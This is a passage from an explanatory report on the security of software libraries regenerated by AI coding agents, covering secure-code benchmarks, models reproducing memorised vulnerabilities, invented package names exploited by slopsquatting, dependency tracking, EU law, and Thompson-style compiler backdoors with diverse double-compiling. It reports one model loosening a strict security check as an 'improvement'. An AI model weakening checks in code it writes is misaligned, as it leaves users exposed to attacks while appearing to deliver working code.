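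Claude 4 Sonnet, running in an agent program called SWE-agent, wrote working code for 57.0% of the tasks, but code that also passed the security tests for only 11.8% of them. The highest score for secure code was 12.9%, from Gemini 3 Pro. In one task, Claude wrote a password check for the web framework Django that gave the right answers but gave some of them too quickly, a flaw that tests of the answers alone can't detect. An attacker could work out which usernames existed by measuring the delay.

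The models in that study are now old. Wu and colleagues, from the National University of Singapore and Alibaba, used their Last Secure Code Benchmark (LSCBench) to test six much newer models: Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6-Sol, GLM-5.3, Qwen3.8-Max, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3. They started from 150 real vulnerabilities in seven languages and made three tasks from each, in which the agent had to fill in missing functions, rewrite whole files, or rebuild a larger part of the project. The specifications covered only what the code should do, and the agents could not see the final tests or search the internet.

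Five of the six models wrote working code for about 90% of the 450 tasks, but the best result for code that was also secure was 25.1%, from Claude Fable 5. The other models scored between 16.4% and 24.7%. At least one model wrote working, secure code for 198 tasks (44%), so a second model could catch some of the first one's mistakes, but all six failed on the other 252.

The type of weakness made a large difference.

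| Weakness | Vulnerabilities | Working and secure, all six models |
|---|---|---|
| Reading or writing the wrong memory | 24 | 34.3% |
| Letting an attacker reach or upload the wrong files | 24 | 24.3% |
| Treating an attacker's text as a command or code | 40 | 23.9% |
| Unsafely turning stored data back into program objects | 7 | 19.0% |
| Letting someone act without permission | 24 | 18.3% |
| Accepting invalid input | 16 | 14.6% |
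| Contacting a server that an attacker chose | 7 | 2.4% |
| Revealing private information | 8 | 0.7% |

The models did best on protections that are part of writing the code well, such as checking that a value fits in the memory set aside for it, and worst on those that depend on a policy missing from the specification, such as who may see a piece of data. The Next.js caching rule is one such policy. The last two rows cover few vulnerabilities, so their exact percentages are unreliable, but every model scored 5% or less on both.

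Agents can test their own code carefully and still leave security flaws in it. In one task, Kimi-K3 had to rebuild a feature for importing archives. It wrote 27 checks, found and fixed a bug involving damaged archives, and ended up with 33 checks. Its code passed all 14 of the researchers' functional tests but failed all four security tests, because it read uploaded files with a method that is not safe enough for untrusted content. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol chose a safer method from the same library.

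Asking for secure code helps more than it used to. When Zhao and colleagues told Claude 4 Sonnet exactly which type of weakness to avoid, its score rose only from 11.8% to 15.1%. Wu and colleagues reran four of their models with one general sentence added asking for secure code. GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, and almost as much of its code worked as before. Just over half of its working solutions were secure, up from a little over a quarter. Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3 also improved greatly, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro hardly changed. The added sentence did little for the two worst types of weakness. A developer who regenerates a library should include such a sentence, but may still have to specify who is allowed to see what.

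All these scores come from tasks chosen because they were risky, so they don't imply that three quarters of all model-written code is vulnerable. Most of these mistakes may not even be possible in a library that formats dates, for example. But the tests check for particular attacks, so code that passes could have other flaws.

### Old flaws that come back

A regenerated library can contain the original's mistakes even if the model isn't shown the original. Experts working with Wu and colleagues examined 20 failed attempts by each of six models. GPT-5.6-Sol often reproduced the project's published code from memory, including the vulnerability, and occasionally loosened a strict check as an "improvement". Claude Fable 5 did the most word-for-word copying. In such cases, the maintainers are no longer part of the supply chain, but their error still enters it through the training data, in a file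 that no longer carries the library's name.

Models also copy flaws from existing code they are given. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents identical tasks and changed only the security of the surrounding code. One experiment used 96 tasks, built from 24 services in four web frameworks, in which the agent added a new web service to a project containing unrelated services. When the existing services were insecure, the share of new services that worked and were secure was an average of 3.4 percentage points lower than when the agent wrote the service with no other services present.

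The effect was much larger in the other experiment, which used five well-known C and C++ projects. The researchers removed code at the site of a known memory-safety flaw and asked the agent to fill the gap. In each of 20 pairs of tasks, similar code elsewhere in the project had the proper safety checks in one version and lacked them in the other. Secure results were 35.4 percentage points less common in the versions without the checks, and every model did worse on those versions. The experiment included the newest models in the study, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

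Telling the agents to be careful about existing code reduced the copying but did not stop it. In the web-service tasks, agents surrounded by secure services wrote more secure code than agents working with no examples. Whether a model should see the original library may therefore depend on that library's quality, since the model can learn the right checks from well-hardened code but can also learn to omit them if the code is flawed. The same applies when a project regenerates only some of its dependencies, because the agent will be writing next to the remaining code.

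When Sun and colleagues asked the agents to review their own vulnerable code from the C and C++ tasks, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. A separate review is therefore worth running, even with the same model. But all the code in that exercise had a flaw, so the result doesn't measure how often a review would raise a false alarm. Claude 4 Sonnet raised many false alarms in SusVibes. When asked to predict which types of weakness a task might involve, it named about seven on average, though usually only one applied, and it still often missed the right one.

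### Comparisons with human programmers

None of these studies gave people the same tasks, so they can't show whether models write less secure code than human programmers do.

| Study | What the agent wrote | Largest scope | Direct comparison with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Features for existing Python projects | About 175 lines on average | No |
| Wu and colleagues | Functions, files and larger parts of projects | Whole small projects | No |
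| Sun and colleagues | New web services and missing C or C++ code | A complete web service | No |

SusVibes doesn't fairly compare the security of code written by models and by people. Zhao and colleagues chose its 186 tasks because a human programmer had introduced a vulnerability in each one, so the original human versions would score zero on security. Claude 4 Sonnet's score of 11.8% therefore doesn't show that it writes more secure code than a person. LSCBench has the same limitation, since it also starts from vulnerabilities in existing code. A fair comparison would give people and agents the same new specifications, with the same time and tools, and run the same hidden tests on both.

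LSCBench comes closest to testing the regeneration of a library. The agent rebuilt the whole project for 68 of the 150 vulnerabilities, where the project had under 8,000 lines, and only part of it for the rest. Working code became less common as the tasks got larger, but each model did at least as well on security when rebuilding a larger part of the project as when filling in functions. Wu and colleagues suggest that an agent filling a gap tends to follow the structure of the vulnerable code around it, while one that designs the whole module chooses its own checks. If so, regenerating a complete library could be safer than having a model patch parts of an old one, although GPT-5.6-Sol's code was secure in just under a third of the larger tasks.

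Even a fair comparison of code written by people and by models would leave out the choice that a library's users face, between new code and a version that people have been attacking and repairing for years. Vinext lost some of those repairs but also avoided some flaws that remained in the original. Which effect is larger probably varies from one library to another, and it depends partly on how much of the original's security its developers wrote down.

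## Patching and shared flaws when every project has its own copy

Someone may find a flaw in a regenerated library, or in the library it replaced, years after the model wrote the code. How soon affected users hear about it depends largely on whether their code still has a public name and version number.

### One flaw followed to its repair

In 2016 a flaw became known in zlib, a widely used compression library. The repair is routine for programs that list zlib as a dependency. Scanners match the name and version numbers in the advisory, CVE-2016-9840, and developers install the corrected release.

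The developers of PointCloudLibrary, which processes 3D scans, had copied code from zlib into their project. The copy had no version number and wasn't listed as a dependency, so no scanner could connect it with the advisory about zlib's flaw. *File-Level Copying Is an Implicit Dependency in Open Source* (He, Mockus and colleagues, 2026) reports that the copy stayed vulnerable for nearly nine years.

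They also examined 690,500 apparent cases of copying between open-source projects. Only 4.25% included a traceable record of the files' origin, and 1.97% included a version. Even developers who copied in a whole third-party library recorded its origin only about 10% of the time. In a separate search, the researchers found 17,314 cases where a developer had copied a file with a known vulnerability into another project. The median delay between the original fix and the repair of the copy was 640 days, among cases where both could be dated.

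He and colleagues found these copies, which were identical to the original files, by comparing file fingerprints. They suggest that scanners look for vulnerable files the same way. That would miss a regenerated library, because the model writes new text. Other tools look for similar rather than identical code, but *VulCoCo* (2025) reports that they often miss code that does the same thing with a different structure. To test such tools, *VulCoCo* used a model to write variations of vulnerable functions, including complete rewrites. A manual check found that the variations kept the flaws.

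| | Declared dependency | Copied file | Regenerated library |
|---|---|---|---|
| A scanner can match its name and version | Yes | No | No |
| A scanner can match its file fingerprint | Yes | Until someone edits the file | No |
| Developers can use the original's fix | By installing an update | Usually, by copying the file again | Only as a guide to writing their own |

A team with a regenerated library may not know which advisories to follow unless it recorded what the code replaced. Mosajjal argues in *AI Coding May Change Which Dependencies We Keep* that a software inventory should still list third-party code that developers have absorbed into their own.

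Copied code is easier to list accurately for vulnerability scanners than regenerated code. If Google had listed its Rust rewrite of giflib simply as giflib, scanners would have warned about CVE-2026-26740, a flaw the rewrite doesn't have. They would also have missed any new mistakes the model had made. An accurate entry would record which library the code replaces, and a person or an agent would then have to check the code against each new advisory.

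A team could also regenerate the library after every advisory, which would be cheap for a function small enough for Lexo. The team would not have to understand the old code, but it would still have to learn about the flaw, test for it, and check the new version for new flaws.

Publishing the regenerated version solves much of the problem. Vinext and giflib-rs have names and version numbers, so one advisory can reach all their users. But those users depend on a publisher again, and they get fixes through the kind of channel that ChainDrop used to deliver malware. A private copy avoids that risk, but no shared advisory covers it.

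### Flaws inherited from training data

A regenerated library can also contain an old flaw from a project the team has never heard of. *Cracks in The Stack* (Jahanshahi and Mockus, 2025) argues that model-written code creates a new type of software supply chain, in which a model's output is in effect a copy of its training code, bugs included, with the origin hidden. Even a cleaned version of the Stack v2, a public collection of source code for training models, with duplicates removed, contained files affected by 6,947 known vulnerabilities. Models can therefore learn from flawed code, but this count doesn't show how often they repeat it.

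*Eradicating the Unseen* (Akhoundali, Rietveld and Hamidi, 2025) traces one security flaw from human programmers to AI models. The flaw occurs in code for a simple file server and can let outsiders read private files. It appeared around 2010 and spread through programming forums and teaching material. The researchers confirmed it in 1,756 GitHub projects, and only 14% of the projects they notified fixed it. When they asked popular chatbots to write a file server, 76 of 80 answers had the flaw. When they asked for a secure one, 56 of 80 still had it.

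Those chatbots are several generations old, so the rates are weak evidence about current models. Programmers had also been copying the mistake for over a decade without AI. Models gave it another way to spread, and neither way leaves a record that a scanner can use.

*LLMs are Bug Replicators*, a 2025 study, tested seven models on completing code at places where developers had once made a mistake, and 44.44% of the bugs the models produced were identical to the historical ones. The figure may overstate how much the models had memorised, because there are sometimes only a few plausible ways to get a short piece of code wrong. Newer models also repeat old flaws, as GPT-5.6-Sol did in the tests by Wu and colleagues. None of these studies measured how often models repeat old flaws when they regenerate a complete library.

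Researchers have built tools to find the likely source of generated code. *CodeGenLink* (2025) searches the web for similar code and its licence, so it doesn't need the model's training data. A match suggests an origin but can't prove that the model learned from that page. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) presents a tool that searches the training data itself. This works only with access to that data, which the companies behind the strongest models generally don't publish.

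### Whether separate copies fail alike

The main security argument for separate copies is that they deny attackers a single target. One attack on the Log4j flaw could work on a huge number of programs because they contained the same code. If each program had its own logging code, an attacker might have to find a different flaw in each. An attacker also couldn't infect private copies by publishing a malicious update, since nobody publishes updates for them.

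The opposing argument is that a few models will write most of these copies, so many of the copies may share the same weaknesses. This could be worse than a flaw in a shared library, because no advisory would list the affected copies. Someone who found the flaw in one program could not notify the owners of the others.

Some evidence suggests that models fail alike. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) gave three models identical requests for small automation scripts. The models made largely the same kinds of mistake in the same kinds of script, and only three vulnerabilities were unique to one model. On the harder tasks that Wu and colleagues set, all six models failed together more than half the time.

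*Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (2026) found that a model tended to repeat its vulnerabilities when researchers reworded a request or asked for a different type of application. Composer repeated them most under rewording, scoring 35.5% on the paper's measure of persistence. But each model had its own mix of weaknesses, so two teams that use the same model are more likely to end up with the same flaws than two teams that use different ones.

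Two programs can have the same type of weakness without being open to the same attack. One regenerated library might omit a permission check when reading a file, and another might omit it when deleting one. An attacker would have to study each separately, whereas an attack on a shared library may work unchanged everywhere the library is used. But superficial differences offer little protection. An automated test by Akhoundali and colleagues confirmed the flaw in all 1,756 file server projects, even though the programmers had used different names and coding styles.

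Separate copies therefore strongly protect against a malicious update to the original library, but how well they protect against accidental flaws is less certain. To measure this, researchers would need to regenerate the same library many times with several models and check how many versions a single attack could affect.

### Invented package names

Invented package names allow a more precise comparison of errors, since two models either invent the same name or they don't. Models sometimes write code that needs a package that doesn't exist. In an attack called slopsquatting, an attacker can register the name and publish malware under it, so that anyone who follows the model's instructions installs the malware.

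Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, collected 576,000 code samples from 16 models. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models and 21.7% of those named by open-source models did not exist. The researchers then took 500 requests that had produced an invented name and repeated each one ten times. The same name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never in 39%. Many of these errors are therefore repeatable, and running the model again will not necessarily remove them. However, 81% of the invented names came from only one model, so different models mostly made different errors.

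*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) repeated the experiment with five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist. The models invented 2,282 different names, and all five produced 104 of them. Those 104 are less than 5% of the invented names but about 42% of all mentions of nonexistent packages. The models therefore look quite different when their lists of invented names are compared, but a developer who runs into an invented name has a good chance of seeing one that all five produce.

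Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee different errors. Churilov combined the names invented by each pair of models and measured the share that both had invented. That share was 18% for the two Claude models and 34% for DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, which come from different companies. *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain* (Li and Gao, 2025) had found much less overlap among four GPT and Llama models, averaging 0.62%, with higher figures within each family.

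*WildCode Revisited* (2025) also points towards more varied errors. It found 47 invented names among 403 Python modules that five newer models used, and concluded that such models tend to make one-off mistakes. Its sample was much smaller than Churilov's, which contained almost 200,000 answers.

Within about six months, people had registered only 25 of these 2,282 names, at least one of them for malware. Researchers or defenders may have registered some of the others to keep attackers from using them.

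These experiments show that separate runs, and even separate models, can repeat exactly the same error, but not how often regenerated libraries will share a vulnerability. An invented package is a factual mistake, and installation fails at once if nobody has registered the name. A vulnerability in working code often comes from a missing check and produces no error message. The rates for invented packages therefore can't be used to estimate the rates for shared vulnerabilities. A regenerated module that uses only the standard library also doesn't need to name any packages.

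### Outdated dependencies and the cost of maintenance

A project that uses a shared library may not install its fixes, even after an advisory is published. In an older study cited by He and colleagues, Kula and colleagues found that 81.5% of the software systems they examined had outdated dependencies. It is therefore often fairer to compare a neglected private copy with a neglected dependency than with an up-to-date one.

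Models that use existing libraries often choose vulnerable versions. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, gave ten models 1,000 programming questions from Stack Overflow and asked them to name the version of each library they used. Depending on the model, 36.7% to 55.7% of the tasks had at least one version with a known vulnerability. For each model, at least 72% of those vulnerabilities were public before its training data ended. The models tended to choose the same few popular, older releases. Asking them for safe versions made no meaningful difference, but giving them suitable versions from an outside source helped considerably.

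The study included only libraries with at least one recorded vulnerability, so the rates for all libraries would be lower. The mistakes are also easy to find. Wang and colleagues matched library names and versions against OSV's database, and any developer can run a scanner that does the same. A flaw in a regenerated library is harder to find, even if it is less likely to be there.

Some security writers favour replacing very small dependencies. The website Open Source Security argued in November 2025 that a team could plausibly have AI write "left pad" type code, since fewer dependencies mean fewer chances of a supply chain attack. Mosajjal, who develops a security service for coding agents' plugins, would consider replacing a short formatting helper this way. A function that pads text may never need a security fix, so a team that regenerates it loses little by no longer receiving advisories.

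Mosajjal and Open Source Security both warn that a team that regenerates a library has to maintain it, which includes keeping up its tests and looking for bugs. Mosajjal would be much more reluctant to regenerate libraries for cryptography or network protocols, whose maintainers spend years dealing with unusual cases. Open Source Security points out that the team has to keep track of its remaining dependencies as well as the code that replaced the others. It considers ordinary dependencies easier to manage, because developers already have tools for listing and updating them.

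The site also doubted that AI could audit code well enough to take over this work. That objection is weaker now that AI has helped uncover many old flaws in Next.js. An agent could regularly review a private library and write the fixes, but each team with its own copy would still have to pay for those reviews, decide which findings are real and release the corrected program separately.

Neither writer offers a firm rule for which libraries to replace, but the original's security history is a reasonable guide. A small function that never handles data from outsiders and has needed no security fixes in ten years is a good candidate. A web framework is a poor one for most teams, because a company with a private replacement for Next.js would have to check dozens of advisories a year against its own code, then look for flaws that Next.js never had.

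### Legal responsibility in the EU

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, makes manufacturers responsible for the security of their whole product, including the parts other people wrote. The manufacturer is the company that sells the product under its own name. The Act covers most software and connected hardware sold in the EU.

Article 13 requires the manufacturer to take due care that imported components, including open-source ones, don't compromise the product's security. If it finds a vulnerability in a component, it must tell the component's maintainer, fix the problem in its own product, and share any fix it writes with the maintainer. The manufacturer must also fix vulnerabilities in code it wrote itself, but there is no outside maintainer to tell or to ask for help.

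In both cases, the product must have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when it goes on sale. The manufacturer must deal with new ones throughout a support period, which normally lasts at least five years. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product. Most of the other duties apply from 11 December 2027.

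The Act has no separate category for code written by a model. The most natural reading is that a company must treat a library it regenerates for its own product as its own code. The company was already responsible for the library as part of its product, so regenerating it doesn't move legal responsibility away from the original maintainers. Volunteers who publish open-source code without any commercial activity don't have a manufacturer's duties under the Act.

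Regeneration may, however, make the company's official inventory less complete. The Act requires a software bill of materials that lists at least the components the product uses directly (its top-level dependencies). A regenerated library is no longer an outside dependency, so the company could probably leave it off the list. It would still have to find and fix the library's flaws throughout the support period.

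## Compiler backdoors and how they can be detected

Whether a person or a model writes a library, other people's tools have to turn it into a program that a computer can run. Those tools could add a backdoor that nobody would find by reading either the original library or the regenerated one. Regeneration therefore leaves the makers of these tools in the supply chain. Security researchers have worked on this problem since the 1970s and can now check some tools without relying only on their makers' word.

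Programmers write source code, which is text that people can read and edit. A processor can't run this text directly, so a program called a compiler translates it into an executable, a file of numbers that stand for very simple instructions the processor can run. Python and JavaScript programs usually run inside another program instead, but someone had to compile that program too. Experts can read executables with special tools, but the work is slow. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, considers it impractical to do repeatedly for a full-sized compiler.

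A compiler has its own source code, often written in the language it compiles. To build a new version of a C compiler written in C, developers need a working C compiler, so they usually use the previous version. Wheeler calls the compiler that produced an executable its parent. The line of parents goes back to a compiler built in another way, for example in a different language. Developers often compile the new source code a second time with the new compiler, so that the compiler itself benefits from its latest improvements. The finished executable depends on all its ancestors, any of which could have added something that is not in the source code.

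### From the Multics review to Thompson's lecture

Paul Karger and Roger Schell pointed out this danger in the US Air Force's 1974 review of Multics. They considered backdoors that an attacker adds to a finished executable, where nobody reading the source code would see them. Customers could remove such a backdoor by recompiling from source, and the Pentagon's contract required the manufacturer, Honeywell, to supply the source code for that purpose. But an attacker could alter the compiler so that it put the backdoor back each time. The Multics compiler was written in PL/I, the language it compiled, so an altered copy could recognize the compiler's source code and add the same alteration to the next version.

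Karger and Schell (2002), in *Thirty Years Later*, also recall testing whether a simpler backdoor would reach customers. They hid one in the copy of Multics that developers used at MIT, and Honeywell unknowingly shipped it to a computer at the Pentagon. The backdoor was harmless as installed, but changing one instruction would have made it dangerous. Although the published review hinted that it existed, nobody found it until about a year later, when it gave an odd error message during a security audit at General Motors.

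Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, read the review and built the kind of compiler backdoor it described. He explained it in his Turing Award lecture of October 1983, published as *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984). He could credit the idea only to an "Unknown Air Force Document", so Karger and Schell later gave him a new copy of the review.

### Thompson's three stages

Thompson starts with a program that prints an exact copy of its own source code. The program stores the text once and uses it twice, first to print the instructions and then to print the stored text itself. This avoids the need for a copy of the text inside the text, another copy inside that, and so on. Such a program can also carry any amount of extra material, which it copies with the rest.

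Thompson shows how a compiler can keep information that its source code no longer contains. His example is the vertical tab, a control character that computers represent as the number 11. Suppose the developers of a C compiler want to let programmers write this character as \v. They first put the number 11 into the compiler's source code and compile it with the old version. The new executable can translate \v, so the developers can replace the number in the source code with \v. When they compile this source code, that executable supplies the number. From then on, every new version of the compiler contains the number 11, even though it no longer appears in the source code.

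The attack combines these two ideas. Thompson added two pieces of code to the C compiler. One acted when the compiler translated the Unix login program, making that program accept a secret password for any account. The other acted when the compiler translated its own source code, putting both pieces into the new executable. After compiling the altered source code once, Thompson could install the resulting compiler and restore the clean source code. Anyone who used that compiler to recompile the login program or the compiler itself from clean source would still get the backdoor.

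Thompson concluded that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He added that no amount of checking source code would protect anyone from untrusted code. The compiler was only an example, and he could have used any program that handles other programs, or a processor's microcode, where a backdoor would be even harder to find.

Taken literally, Thompson's moral rules out nearly all computing, since almost nobody builds their own compiler and processor. Regenerating a library with a model doesn't meet his standard, because the developer didn't write the code personally and still compiles it with other people's tools. Wheeler offers a more practical standard on his website, *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*. He argues that everyone has to trust other people, and that the real problem with Thompson's attack was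 that users had no workable way to check what they were trusting.

### The recovered program

Thompson kept the code for his compiler backdoor. He said at a conference in March 2023 that nobody had ever asked him for it, and Russ Cox asked that September. *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (Cox, 2023) dates the program to between June 1974 and June 1975, soon after the Multics review. The program is only 99 lines long, plus a 20-line script.

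Cox ran the compromised compiler on an emulated early version of Unix. The clean compiler was 10,724 bytes and the compromised one 12,918. When the compromised compiler compiled the clean compiler's source code, the result was again 12,918 bytes and contained the backdoor. Anyone with a clean copy could have seen the difference in size at once, but someone with only the compromised compiler would have had nothing to compare it with.

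Thompson did once test the backdoor on other people, by getting another group at Bell Labs to copy the compromised compiler. The group noticed that the compiler grew slightly each time it compiled itself, because a bug in Thompson's program added an unnecessary byte to its stored text. They experimented until they broke the part that copied the backdoor, which left them with a clean compiler. Thompson isn't sure that they ever understood what they had found. Wheeler wrote in 2009 that nobody had detected the attack, but has since corrected this on his website. He warns against relying on such luck, because a more careful attacker would have kept the size the same.

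Cox also built a small modern version for the Go compiler, and it survived recompilation from clean source in the same way. He was struck by how little code the attack needs. But he thinks attackers have much easier options, since developers routinely download and run strangers' code without checking it.

### Infected programming tools

Criminals have attacked programming tools, although the best-documented cases were simpler than Thompson's. Induc was a virus that spread through Delphi, a programming system popular in Russia and Brazil. When someone ran an infected program on a computer with Delphi, the virus altered a standard library that Delphi included in other programs, so everything compiled there afterwards carried the virus. According to Securelist's *A short history of Induc*, the infected programs included a popular media player, a messaging program and several pieces of malware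 for stealing bank details. The malware's developers must have been using infected copies of Delphi themselves.

The Russian programmer Aleksandr Alekseev identified Induc in August 2009, after it had been spreading for about a year. Antivirus software had missed it because it did nothing except spread. Virus Bulletin's *Win32/Induc.C* (2011) described a new version with additional malicious functions.

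XcodeGhost, discovered in September 2015, affected Apple's Xcode, the software that developers use to build iPhone apps. Xcode was nearly three gigabytes and could be slow to download in China, so some developers got copies from a Chinese file-sharing service. Somebody had altered these copies to add malicious code to the apps built with them. The added code collected details such as the phone's name and language and sent them to the attackers. Palo Alto Networks' *Novel Malware XcodeGhost Modifies Xcode, Infects Apple iOS Apps* confirmed that at least two infected apps had passed Apple's review.

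Vice's *The Fortnite Trial Is Exposing Details About the Biggest iPhone Hack* reports that 128 million customers had downloaded more than 2,500 affected apps, according to internal Apple emails that later came out in a court case. The app developers had not written the malicious code and would not have found it by reading their own source code, but they could have found the extra files by checking Xcode's digital signature.

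XcodeGhost was easier to remove than Thompson's backdoor because a developer could install Apple's genuine copy of Xcode and rebuild the app. Wheeler's website quotes one account of a malicious compiler that worked like Thompson's, from a programmer named Mike Stute. He recalled that a former graduate student had altered a compiler so that it reinfected itself whenever anyone recompiled it and added a secret password to the login program. This is one person's recollection, but it suggests that at least one attacker may have used the whole technique.

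### Diverse double-compiling

Switching from a suspect compiler to another only relocates trust, because the second compiler might be compromised too. Wheeler's method, diverse double-compiling (DDC), uses the second compiler to check the first. An attacker would have to compromise both to escape detection. Henry Spencer suggested the idea in a short online post in 1998, and Wheeler developed it, proved that it works under stated assumptions, and tested it.

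| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| cA | The executable of the suspect compiler |
| sA | The source code from which cA was supposedly built |
| sP | The source code of cA's parent |
| cT | The executable of a second compiler, which the tester trusts for this job |
| c(s, k) | The executable that compiler k produces from source code s |

The procedure has three steps:

1. Compile the parent's source code with the second compiler: stage1 = c(sP, cT).
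2. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with the result: stage2 = c(sA, stage1).
3. Compare stage2 with cA, bit for bit.

DDC doesn't require two different compilers to produce the same executable. People often object that they almost never do, and Wheeler agrees. If two compilers translate a program that prints the sum of 2 and 2, for example, the executables will probably differ, but both will print 4. In DDC, stage1 and the real parent will probably differ in the same way. But they come from the same source code, so if neither contains a backdoor, they should produce the same output when given the same input, which here is sA.

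As a toy example, suppose a compiler's entire source code, S, is the three commands READ, CHANGE and WRITE, and a compiler built from S translates them as 1, 2 and 3. The compiler is its own parent, so sP and sA are both S, and its executable is 123 if it has no backdoor. The second compiler translates the commands as 7, 8 and 9, which have the same effects as 1, 2 and 3 on this imaginary computer.

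The second compiler turns S into 789. Because 789 does the same things as 123, it compiles S into 123. If the suspect executable is also 123, the test gives a match.

Now suppose the suspect executable is 1236, where 6 is a hidden command that adds a 6 to the output whenever the compiler translates S. If a user recompiles S with this compiler, the result is 1236 again, so nothing seems wrong. But DDC still produces 789 and then 123, which doesn't match 1236.

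| | Suspect compiler (cA) | S recompiled with cA | stage1 | stage2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 123 | 123 | 789 | 123 | Match |
| Backdoor in cA only | 1236 | 1236 | 789 | 123 | Mismatch |
| Same backdoor in cA and cT | 1236 | 1236 | 7896 | 1236 | False match |

Thompson's compiler would also pass the recompilation test, since it compiled clean source code to the same 12,918 bytes every time. DDC with a second compiler that lacks the backdoor should produce the clean version of 10,724 bytes.

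### What DDC assumes

The second compiler can be slow, lack most features and even contain a backdoor, provided that nothing in it affects this particular test. The same applies to the computer, the program that compares the files, and how the tester obtained them. The second compiler must still translate sP correctly, including any unofficial language features that the parent's developers used.

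The parent compiler must be deterministic, meaning that it always produces the same output from the same input. This is usually much easier to arrange for a compiler than for a language model. Most compilers are already deterministic or nearly so, but some put the current time into their output or use random numbers, and the tester has to control both.

Wheeler used an automated theorem prover to show that, under these assumptions, if stage2 and cA match, then cA corresponds to sA, meaning that it always behaves as that source code specifies. He also proved that they always match if all the assumptions hold, so a mismatch means that at least one is false. This doesn't necessarily mean that someone has attacked the compiler, because the tester may have used the wrong settings. Wheeler advises testers to begin by repeating the original build with the original parent. He found that this often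 fails because many organisations don't record everything needed to repeat it.

*Certified Compilation based on Gödel Numbers* (2025) points out that DDC relies on having at least one trusted compiler, so it makes an undetected backdoor less likely but can't rule one out. Wheeler accepts this condition but thinks defenders can make it very hard to exploit. They can repeat the test with several compilers, choose them after the attack has taken place, or write a simple one and keep it secret, and an attacker would have to anticipate all of these choices.

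Another objection is that two separately written compilers might contain the same mistake. In a 1980s experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had different programmers write programs to the same specification, and the programs failed on the same inputs more often than chance would predict. Wheeler replies that a self-copying backdoor takes deliberate, skilled work and is very unlikely to appear in two compilers by accident. DDC also depends on how the compilers handle only two pieces of source code, sP and sA, while Knight and Leveson tested their programs on a million inputs. His reply is convincing for backdoors but not for ordinary mistakes, because DDC will report a match if both compilers mistranslate the source code in the same way.

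### What a match proves

A match proves that an executable corresponds to its source code, but the source code itself may still be harmful. If a developer puts a backdoor in the source code and compiles it honestly, DDC will report a match. Someone still has to review both sA and sP, which may be almost the same if the parent is the previous version.

Wheeler gives the example of Microsoft's Visual Studio 2015. In 2016 users discovered that one of its updates was quietly adding code to their programs to collect usage data. DDC would not normally detect this, because Microsoft had added the feature on purpose and the compiler was doing what its source code specified. A reviewer with access to that source code could have found it.

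Reviewers can also miss things. In 2003 somebody tried to add a backdoor to Linux with two lines of code that looked like an ordinary check. The project's records showed that the change had not come through the usual process, and developers who then examined it recognised the attack. DDC lets reviewers work on source code, which they are used to reading, and know that the executable will do what the source code specifies, but it doesn't make such tricks easier to spot. The same limit applies to a regenerated library, since a compiler with no backdoor of its own will still translate any flaw or backdoor that the model put in the source code.

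### Demonstrations and practical use

Wheeler tried DDC on four compilers: a small C compiler called tcc, a small compiler for the language Lisp, a deliberately corrupted version of that Lisp compiler, and GCC, a large C compiler in wide professional use. DDC detected the corrupted compiler, as expected. GCC took much longer to test because many attempts that Wheeler and his colleague Aaron Hatcher thought should work failed, and they had to find out why. These tests show that the method can work on a real compiler and can catch a known backdoor. Because only one of the compilers was corrupted, the tests provide little evidence of how the method would fare against an attacker trying to defeat it.

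As far as Wheeler knows, the first publicly known use of the method outside his own research was on GNU Mes, a small C compiler designed as a starting point for building other software. Its developers compiled it on three versions of Linux, with three major versions of GCC, and got identical executables each time. They later got the same result with tcc. Wheeler welcomes this but thinks it adds only limited confidence, because the three GCC tests used related compilers and many of the same system components. A backdoor that all of them had inherited could have gone unnoticed.

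DDC also can't help if nobody can make a second compiler for the language. Wheeler worries that patents, or copyright in programming interfaces, could prevent people from writing one. Hardware poses a further difficulty because comparing two chips is far harder than comparing two files.

### Reproducible builds

DDC works only if the tester can repeat a build exactly. A reproducible build produces a bit-for-bit identical program whenever someone uses the same source code and tools. Many builds aren't reproducible because they record the time, a folder name or the user's name. Cox ran into this with Thompson's program, where two copies of the compromised compiler differed at first only because each contained the name of its source file.

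Reproducible builds are useful for ordinary programs as well as compilers. In the attack on the software company SolarWinds, malware changed a source file while the company was building its product, so customers received a backdoor that was not in the stored source code. If other people can rebuild a program on their own computers and compare the results, they can detect this kind of tampering. This would also have exposed flatmap-stream, whose harmful code was only in the npm package, but not the first ChainDrop packages, which were correctly built from altered source code.

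A reproducible build is a stronger check than signed provenance because users can rely on several independent people getting the same result, rather than having to trust the build system. The check only works if somebody rebuilds the software, however, and Cox observed in 2023 that almost nobody checked whether the programs in systems such as Linux matched their source code.

*Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (2025) traces interest in reproducible builds to Thompson's lecture. Tor Browser, which people use to browse anonymously, was an early adopter. Its developers began to offer reproducible builds in 2013 because they feared targeted attacks on their users.

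In May 2026, *Reproductibilité obligatoire, tests de paquets binaires et nouvelle architecture* (Sibaud, 2026) reported that Debian now requires packages in its testing version, which will become Debian 14, to be reproducible. Packages that fail the test can't enter the testing version or stay in it. Among packages that are the same for every type of processor, 23,371 passed and 414 failed, a success rate of about 98%.

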